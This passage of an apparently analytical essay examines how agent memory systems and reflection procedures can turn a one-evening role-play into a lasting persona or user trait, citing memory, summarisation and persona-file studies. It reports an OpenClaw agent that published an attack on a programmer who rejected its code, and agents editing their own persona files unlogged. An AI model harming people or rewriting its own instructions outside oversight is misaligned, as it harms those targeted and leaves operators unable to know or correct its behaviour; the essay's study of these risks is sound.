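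*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps one block always in the window but reserves it for the user's identity, preferences and key relationships. That leaves no obvious place for "The assistant is a captain", though "Dana wants a captain" could still go in as a preference. Records of events are dated, and updating one creates a new entry that refers to the old one. The permanent block has the weakest record of past changes, because the model can replace text in it or rewrite it entirely, and the system compresses it automatically when it is full.

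### Agents that keep their self-description in a file

Some newer agents keep their persona in an ordinary text file. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on a computer and connects it to messaging apps. Its persona file is SOUL.md. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw puts this file and several others into the model's context window on every turn, and agents can modify their own configuration.

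OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* encourages agents to change the file. It states that the agent wakes up fresh each session and that its files are its memory, and it ends with "This file is yours to evolve." It also contains an instruction to tell the user about any change. If the agent complied, Dana would hear about a new line on Tuesday and could object to it, which a silent edit in MemGPT would not allow.

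Advice on what to put in the file could make the loss of a frame more likely. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends short, sharp rules about tone, humour and default bluntness, and warns against turning the file into a life story or a changelog. This is sensible advice for a file that the model reads constantly, but it rules out entries like "On Tuesday Dana asked for a captain role-play for one evening; it ended" and favours ones like "Be Dana's gruff captain", which omits that the role-play was temporary. The guide does advise users who want a stable personality to keep the instructions versioned, so that the history exists somewhere else.

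OpenClaw has a better place for Tuesday's events. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, describes daily logs in files named by date, from which the agent periodically writes important points to a long-term memory file. This additional write could also leave out that the events were part of a game, but the dated log would still show when the game took place. The agent can edit any of these files, including the logs.

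Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, also uses a SOUL.md file. Nous Research's *use soul with hermes* explains that the file comes first in the system prompt, replaces the built-in identity and has no "wrapper language" around it. Hermes scans the file for signs of prompt injection, or text planted to hijack a model. A line about a gruff captain probably wouldn't trigger the scan, and the prompt would have no label showing whether a developer wrote the line long ago or the agent added it recently.

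In 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had rejected its code for a Python library. The agent's anonymous operator later released its persona file, SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reprinted in full in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). Several lines closely match a prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide that users can paste in to make an agent blunter. "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" are in neither that prompt nor the template, and the operator did not know when they had been added or changed. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator supplied some lines and the agent added others, but he has no log to confirm this, so the case doesn't establish that the agent rewrote its own character. It does show that without a record of who changed a persona file, even the person running the agent may not know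 where its instructions came from.

Researchers have begun to restrict these edits. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) did not let the OpenClaw agents it studied write to their own SOUL.md files. The researchers wanted to prevent "personality drift", which they say Shambaugh documented, though Shambaugh's own claim about the file is weaker. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another agent framework, raises the concern that an agent may still be named "code-reviewer" after edits have turned its persona into that of a general assistant. The designers acknowledge that they have no way to detect this.

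*L3M* (2026) treats a persona more like computer code. Each agent works from its own copy on a separate branch, and its improvements reach the shared persona only if a human publishes them. Dana's captain could still become part of one agent's copy, but it would reach other agents only if a reviewer approved it. The version history could also show when a line appeared, which MJ Rathbun's operator could not say.

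## How generative agents turn events into statements about character

A MemGPT agent may turn an event into a trait when it saves a note, but the program doesn't require it to. Generative agents do it on a schedule. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues used ChatGPT to run 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town modelled on *The Sims*. Each character started with a paragraph about its job and relationships, then planned its days, talked to the others and stored what happened. Two or three times a day, a model used each character's records to write more general statements, called reflections.

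Smallville can't show re-authoring directly because its characters have no user and no sessions. It is relevant to the argument's first premise, that writing a memory tends to drop the frame, because reflection is designed to write statements like "Dana relies on the captain" into memory.

### The memory stream

Each agent has a memory stream, a list of records in plain English. Every record has the time when the program created it and the time when the program last retrieved it. Most are observations, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". The whole stream would not fit in the context window and would distract the model if it did, so the program scores the records and passes on the best ones. The score has three parts:

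- **Recency** starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.995 for each game hour since the program last retrieved the record.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the record is created. The prompt asks for the "likely poignancy" of the memory, with brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
- **Relevance** measures how close the record is in meaning to the current query. A model turns both texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), and the program calculates the cosine of the angle between them.

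The program rescales each part so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1. It then adds them up:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

Suppose an assistant used this method for Dana. On Thursday Dana asks about a spreadsheet, and the program searches for "What is the assistant's relationship with Dana?" Smallville's agents run a query like this before they react to someone. The raw numbers here are invented, and the last column adds the rescaled values for recency, importance, and relevance, in that order.

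| Record | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana tells the captain, "I'd be lost without you." | 48 | 6 | 0.70 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.00 |
| Dana asks for help with a spreadsheet. | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.45 |
| Dana asks for a gruff captain just for tonight. | 48 | 3 | 0.50 | 0 + 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90 |
| Dana ends the game. | 48 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

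A record's recency score is about 0.79 after 48 hours and 0.99 after two, and rescaling turns these into 0 and 1. If only two records fit, the model receives the statement that Dana would be lost without the captain, but neither of the records that show it was part of a game. A modern context window would easily hold all four records, and a stream with hundreds of records would give less extreme scores. But the importance prompt would still put the game records at a disadvantage, because it has the model rate how poignant each memory is, and ending a game is not very poignant. Retrieving a record also resets its recency to 1, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again.

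These ratings can affect what an agent does. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes an exercise that gives negative memories higher importance scores, and this small change measurably shifts the agents' behaviour over time.

### The reflection procedure

Park and colleagues added reflection because agents with only observations generalised poorly. They asked Klaus, a simulated student, to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Without reflections, Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour, because the two met most often, though only in passing. With reflections, he chose Maria, who also does research.

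A reflection takes five steps:

1. The program adds up the importance scores of the latest events and starts a reflection when the total exceeds 150.
2. The model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes the three "most salient high-level questions" that they could answer. One example is "What is the relationship between Klaus Mueller and Maria Lopez?"
3. The program uses each question as a search query and gathers relevant records, including earlier reflections.
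4. The model infers five "high-level insights" from those records and cites the ones it used by number.
5. The program stores each insight in the memory stream, with pointers to the cited records.

One result was the statement that Klaus is "dedicated to his research on gentrification", for which the model cited four records. The program can then retrieve this statement like any other record, and later reflections can cite it. This produces what Park and colleagues call a reflection tree, with observations as its leaves and more abstract statements towards the top.

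Reflections can also shape an agent's description of itself. At regular intervals the program searches the stream for the agent's "core characteristics", its current occupation and its feelings about its recent progress. A model summarises the results, and the program puts this summary into many later prompts, together with the agent's name, age and traits. The summary serves much the same purpose as MemGPT's persona block, but it can change whenever the records it is based on change, without the agent deciding to edit it.

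### Why a reflection is more than a summary

Feng, Feng and Qin (2023), in *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents*, see no deep difference between the two. They call the step that produces three questions "extreme summarization" and the step that produces insights "citation-based summarization". This is a fair description of the task, since in both steps a model reads many records and writes something much shorter.

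A summary should condense its sources and add nothing they don't support, while a reflection is supposed to go beyond them. If Klaus spent four afternoons in the library, a summary can report that. The reflection "Klaus is dedicated to his research" also explains why he was there and suggests where he will be next week. It could be false even if every record behind it is true. Elsewhere in the paper, Klaus has "an impending deadline", which would explain the afternoons just as well.

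People often make this kind of mistake about each other, and psychologists call it the fundamental attribution error. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), following Lee Ross, defines it as the tendency "to underestimate the impact of situational factors" and overestimate that of character. A role in a game is a strong situational factor. Park and colleagues didn't check whether their model made this error, but a prompt for high-level insights about a person could easily produce it.

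Real summaries can also contain inferences, such as the "teasing bond" in version C. Adding that bond is a mistake when the model is prompted for a summary, but it is part of the task when the model is prompted for insights.

### Dana's evening as a reflection tree

Dana's game would probably not trigger a reflection on its own. Ten messages with an average importance of 4 add up to 40, well short of 150. The reflection would come later, perhaps after Dana had also asked about recipes and a tax form, and the model would read all of this together. The tree might then include these records:

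| No. | Record | Cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana asks the assistant to play a gruff captain just for tonight. | |
| 2 | Dana asks the captain for the next chore. | |
| 3 | The captain calls Dana a barnacle and orders the dishes done. | |
| 4 | Dana tells the captain, "I'd be lost without you." | |
| 5 | Dana ends the game. | |
| 48 | Dana asks for help with a tax form. | |
| 101 | Dana relies on the captain. | 2, 3, 4 |
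| 160 | Dana copes best when someone else takes charge. | 48, 101 |

In step 4 of the procedure, the model writes record 101, which turns three lines of banter into a fact about Dana. The model could have summarised records 2 to 4 as "Dana took orders from the captain on Tuesday." Instead, record 101 uses "relies", a state verb, which in Semin and Fiedler's terms has no clear end, so Tuesday's behaviour now seems to continue. The record also attributes to Dana a feeling that may have belonged only to the sailor Dana was playing.

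The frame may have been lost one step earlier. A question like "What is the relationship between Dana and the captain?" presupposes a relationship, and a search based on it could easily miss records 1 and 5. But losing the frame and adding the trait are separate errors. A model could read all five records and still write "Dana relies on the captain", or read only the banter and write no more than "Dana took orders from a captain."

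Record 160 is worse because it drops the word "captain", the last hint that any of this was role-play. A reader who follows its citations down the tree will find the banter and the tax form, but not "just for tonight" or the end of the game, because no record cites those.

The procedure also allows a better insight, such as "Dana likes being ordered about in a game when there are chores to do (because of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5)". This also goes beyond the records, and one evening is weak evidence for it, but it preserves the fact that the orders were part of a game. After thirty such evenings, it would be useful information about Dana.

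### The evidence that reflection helps

Park and colleagues tested reflection by removing it, a method called ablation. They ran the town for two game days with the full system, then asked each agent 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. They collected five sets of answers for each agent: one using its full memory, three using reduced versions of that memory, and one from a crowdworker who had studied the agent's life and answered in its voice. They then recruited 100 people to watch a replay of an agent's life and rank the answers from most to least believable. They converted the rankings into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games.

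| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the two lowest-scoring conditions. Removing reflections lowered the score by about 3.0 points, and removing plans as well lowered it by another 1.2. In one interview, Maria had to think of a birthday present for Wolfgang. Without reflections, Maria didn't know what Wolfgang liked, despite their many conversations, but with reflections, Maria suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

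This is a good reason to use reflection, but it is limited evidence of whether the reflections were true. The raters judged believability, and a confident answer can be believable but wrong. All the agents had also gone through the same two simulated days with reflection switched on, and the reduced versions lost access to it only for the interview. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare, but it could not show how a character would have developed without reflection. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) reports that agents without reflection began giving repetitive responses within 48 simulated hours, but Park and colleagues ran no such simulation.

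### Isabella's new interests

Park and colleagues also saw a character's interests change. Isabella, who runs a café, was planning a Valentine's Day party, and other agents suggested ideas such as a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These did not fit Isabella's interests, but Isabella rarely said no. Park and colleagues write that the interests of others shaped Isabella's own over time. When they asked whether Isabella liked English literature, Isabella replied, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!"

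Here, going along with a suggestion for one evening seems to have become part of how the agent describes itself, but the paper does not isolate reflection as the cause. Park and colleagues suspect instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, because it seemed to make all the agents too cooperative. A reflection such as "Isabella is interested in literature" could have produced the answer, as could the original conversations about Shakespeare, if the program retrieved them. A model that tends to agree might also have said yes with no memory of the party. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the town with and without reflection and ask Isabella the same question before and after each run.

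Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MicroVerse*, came closer to such a test by changing how often agents reflect. They put 25 agents in a world where water is scarce. Each agent had a fixed profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a second copy that it could rewrite only while reflecting. At importance thresholds of 40, 80 and 150, 5, 2 and 1 agents respectively changed their profiles. Higher thresholds make agents reflect less often and so give them fewer chances to rewrite, which made some such pattern likely, and each threshold was run only once. Ng and colleagues also warn that the prompt, which shows an agent both profiles, may imply that change is expected.

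The measurements cover what the agents wrote about themselves, which may differ from what they did. In an earlier pilot, an agent called Hale rewrote its profile five times without completing a trade, and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception".

Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) argue in *ID-RAG* that when identity and daily events share one memory, trivial recent records can overshadow an agent's important traits. They simulated a mayoral election and gave the two candidates a separate store of beliefs, values and traits. By the fourth of seven time steps, these candidates recalled their identity better than candidates with a memory like Smallville's, with all three models tested. If this carries over to assistants, a captain in the memory stream could influence the persona more over time, both because records about the captain pile up and because the assistant's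 original description becomes harder to retrieve among them. Platnick and colleagues wrote the identities by hand and kept them fixed, but their general design lets an agent update the store with new reflections, which could add the captain to it.

### Systems that store a portrait or a relationship

In Smallville, the model generates the questions used for reflection, so there might never be one about a relationship. Some chatbots instead have a fixed place for statements about relationships, which the model has to fill.

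*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a memory built for an AI companion called SiliconFriend. It stores timestamped conversations, daily and global summaries of events, a daily analysis of the user's personality, and a global portrait of the user. The prompt for the daily personality analysis is "Based on the following dialogue, please summarize the user's personality traits and emotions." Another prompt turns these analyses into a "highly concise and general summary of the user's personality", which accompanies every conversation.

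The portrait is about the user, so it has no obvious place for "The assistant is a captain". But the daily prompt is worded as if a day's chat reveals personality traits. After Tuesday, a model might well write that Dana is playful and likes firm direction. If the captain appeared on several days, that description could end up in the global portrait, and SiliconFriend would then adapt its replies as if Dana liked firm direction.

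MemoryBank can also forget, which may make the problem worse. It estimates the fraction of a memory that remains as R = e^(−t/S), where t is the time since the memory was last recalled and S is its strength. S starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each recall. If t is in days, a memory that has never been recalled falls to about 5% after three days, while one recalled once is at 22% three days after the recall. Zhong and colleagues, who call the model "highly simplified", define memory pieces as conversation turns and event summaries, which leaves out the portrait. Dana's "just for tonight" could therefore fade while the trait inferred from that evening stays.

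The researchers' main test would not have caught the mistake of treating a trait seen on one day as lasting. ChatGPT played 15 users over ten days, each with a set personality, so their traits did last. The test's 194 questions also measured only recall of what had come up in the conversations.

COMEDY, a system presented in *Beyond Retrieval* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024), records the relationship between the user and the chatbot. A model first writes memories of each session and then compresses them into one text with three fields: "User Description", "Relationship Description" and "Event Description". The prompt used to create its training data includes an instruction to describe "the level of intimacy shown in the dialogue" in the second field. COMEDY has no database of old messages to search, so this text is the model's only record of earlier sessions when it replies.

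The conversations come from X Eva, a Chinese platform where users invent the AI characters they talk to. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a fan talks to a singer called Lin Mei-Ji. The relationship field begins "Intimate relationship" and describes the fan as "full of love for Lin Mei-Ji". Nothing in the text indicates that the singer is an invented character. This omission may be harmless on X Eva, where users return to the same character and want it to stay the same. It would be serious for a general assistant that had played a singer only once.

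The same example contains a plain error. According to the session memories, the character, Lin Mei-Ji, has insomnia and stays up late. The compressed text instead attributes the problem to the user, describing the fan as "troubled by sleep issues, possibly affecting his emotional state" in both the user field and the relationship field. One example can't show how often this happens, but Chen and colleagues use it to illustrate their method without commenting on the error.

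COMEDY would probably act on such an error. Chen and colleagues trained one version on pairs of responses, marking the response that agreed with the compressed memory as better than the one that contradicted it. A user would want this when the memory is right. Human raters gave the best version of COMEDY an average of 1.28 out of 3, compared with 1.13 for GPT-4 with a search over session memories. They scored qualities such as coherence, consistency and how human the chatbot seemed, but no scale measured whether the relationship field was accurate.

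### What citations can and can't do

One safeguard is to make the model cite evidence for each reflection, as Smallville's agents do. Du calls this reflection grounding. In Du's example, a software agent concludes that an online service is unreliable. If the agent has to cite three specific failures, it is less likely to generalise without evidence, and a person can check the failures later. Du grants that the cited cases may still be unrepresentative.

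"Dana relies on the captain" passes this test because it cites three real records, all about Dana and the captain. A citation shows where a claim came from, but not that the claim follows from the cited record. Here, the model did not cite the records showing that the game was for one night and is over, and a rule that requires supporting evidence gives it no reason to mention them.

In some tasks, the results can show that an agent's notes are wrong. In Reflexion, an agent that has failed a task writes a critique of its attempt and reads it before trying again. According to *Honest Lying* (2026), this method solved 91% of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. If the program still fails its tests, that suggests the critique missed something. Even so, *Honest Lying* describes agents that store a false account of their failure and keep acting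 on it over several attempts. There is no such test for a statement about Dana's character, which Dana could correct only after learning that it exists.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, finds the same gap across systems that learn by reflection. The agent can put a lesson into lasting memory on its own judgment, with no separate check that the lesson is true. One remedy the survey describes is to have other models decide what to store. In Dana's case, those models would need to see more than the cited records, because records 2, 3 and 4 give some support to the idea that Dana relies on the captain, and only records 1 and 5 show that it was a game.

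## What summaries keep and what they drop

The argument that a passing role can become permanent assumes that summaries tend to drop the frame, such as Dana's "just for tonight". Nobody seems to have counted how often summaries of role-play lose such words. But one real summary of role-play is public, and several studies measure how often models lose comparable details, such as dates, doubts and conditions.

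### A pelican and a walrus

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) published parts of the profile ChatGPT had compiled about him, about six weeks after it began drawing on all of a user's past chats. He got the text by asking ChatGPT to copy out everything under four headings. One of these, "Assistant Response Preferences", included a note that the user "sometimes adopts a lighthearted or theatrical approach" but "always expects practical and actionable content underneath the playful tone". The note's examples were two personas Willison had requested, "a highly dramatic pelican" and "a Russian-accented walrus".

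This summary is partly successful. "Sometimes" shows that the playful manner is occasional, and "request" shows that the personas were Willison's idea and not the assistant's own character. The profile also calls the personas "entertaining", which marks them as play. A summary like version C of Dana's evening would say something like "The assistant is Willison's Russian walrus", and nothing in the passage resembles that.

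The passage leaves out when Willison made these requests and whether each game ended. Other entries have dates, such as one that places the conversations about pelicans between June and October 2024, but the personas don't, so a single evening with a walrus persona would look the same as a weekly habit. A sample of chats also couldn't justify the word "always", although the exaggeration probably helps here by steering later replies towards useful content. The passage could also lead a model to offer a walrus persona unasked, because it comes under a heading about response preferences.

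Willison had worried that an occasional silly conversation, such as one with the instruction "pretend to be a Russian Walrus", would influence later chats too much. After reading the profile, Willison conceded that the model had "quite good taste" in how it summarized the chats, although most of the post objects to ChatGPT putting all this text into every conversation without permission.

The profile's account of Willison's interest in birds was less careful. It described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans", and the evidence it listed included jokes and fictional scenarios about pelicans as well as questions about migration. Willison agreed that it had "picked up on the pelican thing", but protested, "I have other interests though!"

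One profile can't show what ChatGPT usually did. Willison had asked it many technical questions, so a few games stood out as exceptions and "sometimes" was easy to infer. If Dana had had only four conversations, one of them with a captain, a model would have had much less to compare the captain with. ChatGPT also produced the copy of the profile, so the stored text may have differed in places.

Willison did want some personas to last. In the post, he suggests a woodworking project in which ChatGPT is always a pangolin and remembers earlier lessons, "without any of that leaking through" to other chats. OpenAI released memory confined to a single project in August 2025. This can keep a role inside its project even if the summary doesn't mention that limit, because other conversations don't receive the summary.

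### A persona that kept coming back

In *ChatGPT Persona. Non-standard interactions*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports a much worse outcome after inventing several characters with GPT-3.5, including a rich socialite named Amber Summers. About four months later, with a newer model, ChatGPT still showed Amber's mannerisms and preferences in ordinary new chats. When the user asked ChatGPT who it was, it described Amber in detail.

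The cause is unknown. Another participant suggested that ChatGPT might have saved a note that it should act like Amber, or that the user might have described Amber in the custom instructions and forgotten about it. To check, the participant proposed asking ChatGPT to print the text that came before the conversation, but the thread contains no result. Amber would be a case of re-authoring if a saved note was responsible, but if the custom instructions were responsible, ChatGPT was correctly following a standing persona the user had written.

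A persona can also seem to return because the user's new messages prompt the model to recreate it. Someone else in the thread had deleted all saved memories and custom instructions, opened a new chat with an affectionate companion called Artis, and felt that Artis recognised them. ChatGPT's explanation was that it responded to the user's phrasing and expectations. A model's account of its own workings is poor evidence, but a message that greets an old companion by name does give the model many cues for how to reply.

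### How closely memories match the conversation

Larger samples give a better idea of what is typical. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of people who had donated their data. In 96% of cases, the researchers found no explicit request to remember anything, so ChatGPT had decided on its own what to store. They then had a model compare each memory with the user's messages and earlier memories:

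| Rating | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

This is a fairly good record, and some ratings were probably too low because the judging model could not access files that users uploaded. Two of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 memories, and their ratings matched the model's about 94% of the time.

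The paper's best-known figure is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure is less informative about frames because it is based on shared words. "Gruff" and "captain" both appear in Dana's request, so "The assistant is Dana's gruff captain" would score well even though it leaves out "just for tonight".

Some of the examples come close to role-play. One user mentioned having reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House "in this model", and ChatGPT stored the change as one "in their model". Without those three words, which serve as Lewis's prefix, the memory would imply that the user had changed a real constitution. Another user asked ChatGPT to give somebody a more interesting occupation than travel writer and photographer. ChatGPT stored that this person's occupation "has been changed to a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand". The person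 was presumably a fictional character, but ChatGPT didn't record that. A third user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but treats one request as evidence of a lasting taste.

ChatGPT also seemed more likely to store lasting information. Among memories about a user's mental states, 73% included desires and 14% included emotions, which fits OpenAI's policy of leaving out short-lived details. This policy could protect Dana, because ChatGPT might not store a one-evening game. But it could also lead a model to describe the game as a lasting preference so that it qualifies for storage. The figures can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they cover only what ChatGPT stored.

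Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, used a stricter standard. They took 400 memories that two systems had written from long benchmark conversations, and split each one into the claims that must all be true for the memory to be true. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", for instance, requires evidence of the move, the job and the causal link. By this standard, version C of Dana's evening makes at least three claims. The conversation supports the claim that the assistant played a gruff captain, but Dana's "Game over" contradicts the claim that it still is one, and no message establishes a "teasing bond".

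The passages that the systems cited supported only 53.5% of the memories from one set of conversations and 47.0% from the other. When Liu and Zhao included as many as 12 more passages from the earlier history, these shares rose to 79.5% and 77.0%. They could reach a verdict on 391 of the 400 memories, and 78 of those (20%) were still unsupported or contradicted. The abstract gives the share still unsupported as 17–21%. Models supplied most of the labels, but people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels in it.

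The 20% can't be compared directly with the 9% of ChatGPT memories that were weakly supported or worse, because the systems, conversations and standards all differed. The stricter standard is more useful for frames, though, because a frame is often only a few words long, and a general rating of how well a memory matches a conversation can overlook one missing qualification.

Systems also leave out a lot. *DyadMem* compared memories that 20 models wrote from one session at a time with entries that human reviewers had checked. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, captured only 24% of the entries. A system might therefore record nothing about Dana's evening.

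The benchmark also tested whether models remove entries that are no longer true, as a system would need to do after "Game over" if it had already stored the captain. Even when starting from a correct memory, the best model scored 41 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken deletions. These results combine all six kinds of memory in the benchmark, so they don't show how well models handle the agent's role in particular.

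### From the past into the present

Version C puts Tuesday's game into the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for the same change in summaries of science. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and checked whether each drew broader conclusions than its source. They counted a move from the past to the present tense as one kind of broadening. For example, an abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and a model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" it. With that change, a result about the people in one study can be read as a claim about anyone who drinks coffee.

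Another kind of change was extending a claim about a limited group to a whole category. The third was turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, a model wrote that doctors should consider a diet that the abstract had only supported.

The table shows, for the six newer models, how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts included a broad claim that the abstract did not. Peters and Chin-Yee tested a simple request for a summary and a version that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

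| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

The four older models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. Summaries from GPT-3.5 Turbo and all three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Summaries from the other six models drew broad conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts.

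Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with experts who had summarised 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion (the chance that it did divided by the chance that it didn't) were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

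Experts and some models wrote short texts that kept the limits, which supports the objection that summarising does not have to remove them. But the experts were writing for other specialists, and other people may be less careful. The comparison with experts covered 600 summaries and no Llama model, but Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* applied its roughly fivefold difference to ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries".

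The study ended in March 2025, and developers have since replaced all ten models. Newer versions may do better, but in the study, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 broadened conclusions more often than the older models did.

### From a plan or rumour to a fact

A summary can also present a hope as something already happening. One of the conversations that Liu and Zhao studied mentioned that Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy, but the stored memory described Brown as "actively building" it. The conversation also described Brown's friends and contacts as generally supportive, and the memory turned this into support for the academy. Both details had a source in the conversation, but together they made the academy seem to be already under way.

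Such errors became much more common as models repeatedly rewrote their memories. Liu and Zhao tracked errors about when something happened and errors about whether it was planned, uncertain or real:

| Model | Kind of error | First version | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Time | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Planned, uncertain or real | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Time | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Planned, uncertain or real | 12.0% | 92.6% |

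Liu and Zhao warn that rewriting alone may not have caused the increase, because the groups of memories and some settings also changed between rounds. Even so, the low starting rates are a reason not to judge a system only by its first summary. A memory that correctly described Dana's captain as a game could still lose that detail later.

Hearsay is a closer parallel to a game, because a speaker who says "someone said" doesn't vouch for what follows, much as with "let's pretend". *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example from mem0, a widely used memory program. Given the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg", mem0 stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which states the rumour as fact and adds a date that nobody had mentioned.

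Kwon, an independent researcher, examined stored memories that could mislead a later reader. Of 20 such memories from conversations containing hearsay, 11 (55%) had lost a hedge, a source or some other sign of how reliable the claim was. Of 29 from business emails, only 2 (7%) had. These percentages cover only the misleading memories, not everything the systems stored. The conversations were constructed to contain hearsay, so 55% is probably too high for ordinary ones.

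The labels are another weakness. Kwon labeled the email memories alone and, on a second look, gave the same label in 28 of 40 cases. Kwon therefore trusts the direction of the difference more than its size.

The direction is still useful, because it shows that a low error rate on one kind of material can hide a serious problem with another. If most chats are about recipes and spreadsheets, a random sample will contain few temporary roles for a summary to get wrong, so a system could score well even if it handles those roles badly.

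The other 27 bad email memories contained claims that were false, invented or merely inferred. In one case, somebody had asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could build a report, and the memory read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics". The model inferred a relationship because the two names appeared together, which is about as weak as the evidence for version C's "teasing bond".

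### When a behaviour has a condition

A persona rule can have a condition, as in "The assistant talks like a captain, but only during the game." In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether four memory systems, including mem0, preserve such rules. The researchers wrote short essays about invented people and pets, each with one conditional habit among several unconditional facts. They then described a situation and asked whether the habit would occur.

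Captain Aurelio, one of these characters, recites a short naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. The retrieved memories included the proverb, its soft delivery and its place as a ritual, but omitted that it depended on tea. When asked whether Aurelio would recite it after an offer of biscuits and no drinks, the model answered "Maybe — not certain" when the correct answer was no.

In another example, Thorne builds miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The system kept the automatons and a chart on which Thorne tracks his motivation, but lost the threshold of 8. Both memories look detailed, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that something was missing.

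The test had an easy and a hard version with 100 questions each. In the easy version, one sentence contained the whole rule, so a system could succeed by copying it. In the hard version, the researchers spread the rule over three non-adjacent sentences and avoided phrases such as "only if". All four systems compressed the hard essays too much, either changing the message or removing essential details.

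The hard version is more like Dana's evening. Dana says "Just for tonight" at the start and "Game over" at the end, with the captain's orders in between. But Dana's phrases are explicit, so they should be easier to keep than the hints in the hard essays.

Giving the memory systems a stronger model did not generally improve their results and sometimes made them worse, partly because stronger models could write longer memories that cluttered the context. Garg and colleagues blame the systems' design more than the models' intelligence. They also tested a system that stored whole conversations unchanged, and it had its best results on these conditional rules, as one would expect if summarising loses the conditions.

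### What designers ask models to write

Some of these differences may come from the instructions for writing summaries. The summary prompt in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised models affect people over time, instructs the model to be as specific as possible about the user and to give a neutral, factual account of the conversation. It gives "has fond childhood memories of eating fondue" as a better entry than "likes fondue". A model following this prompt would be more likely to write "Dana asked for a gruff captain on Tuesday" than "Dana likes gruff captains".

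*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026) describes nearly the opposite policy. Its system generates human-like private messages between personas. After each session, a model updates what one persona remembers about the other. The update keeps preferences, recurring concerns and "relationship state", but discards "transient dialogue events and repeated goodbyes". This makes sense for characters meant to develop a relationship.

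Applied to Dana's evening, the same policy could produce version C even if the model made no mistake. The summary could keep the teasing bond, which is part of the state of the relationship, and drop the game, which is a transient event. It could also drop "Game over, thanks" because that looks a lot like a goodbye.

A general instruction to be accurate may not prevent this. Across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, asking them to avoid inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by 90%, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, but they did not test this. Reducing the randomness of the model's output worked better, with odds 76% lower at the lowest setting than at a commonly used one.

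### Why a lost frame is hard to catch

Another safeguard would be to have a second model compare each memory with the conversation before the system stores it. Liu and Zhao tried this with three models and several ways of checking. Depending on the model and method, the checkers approved 59% to 90% of the unsupported memories.

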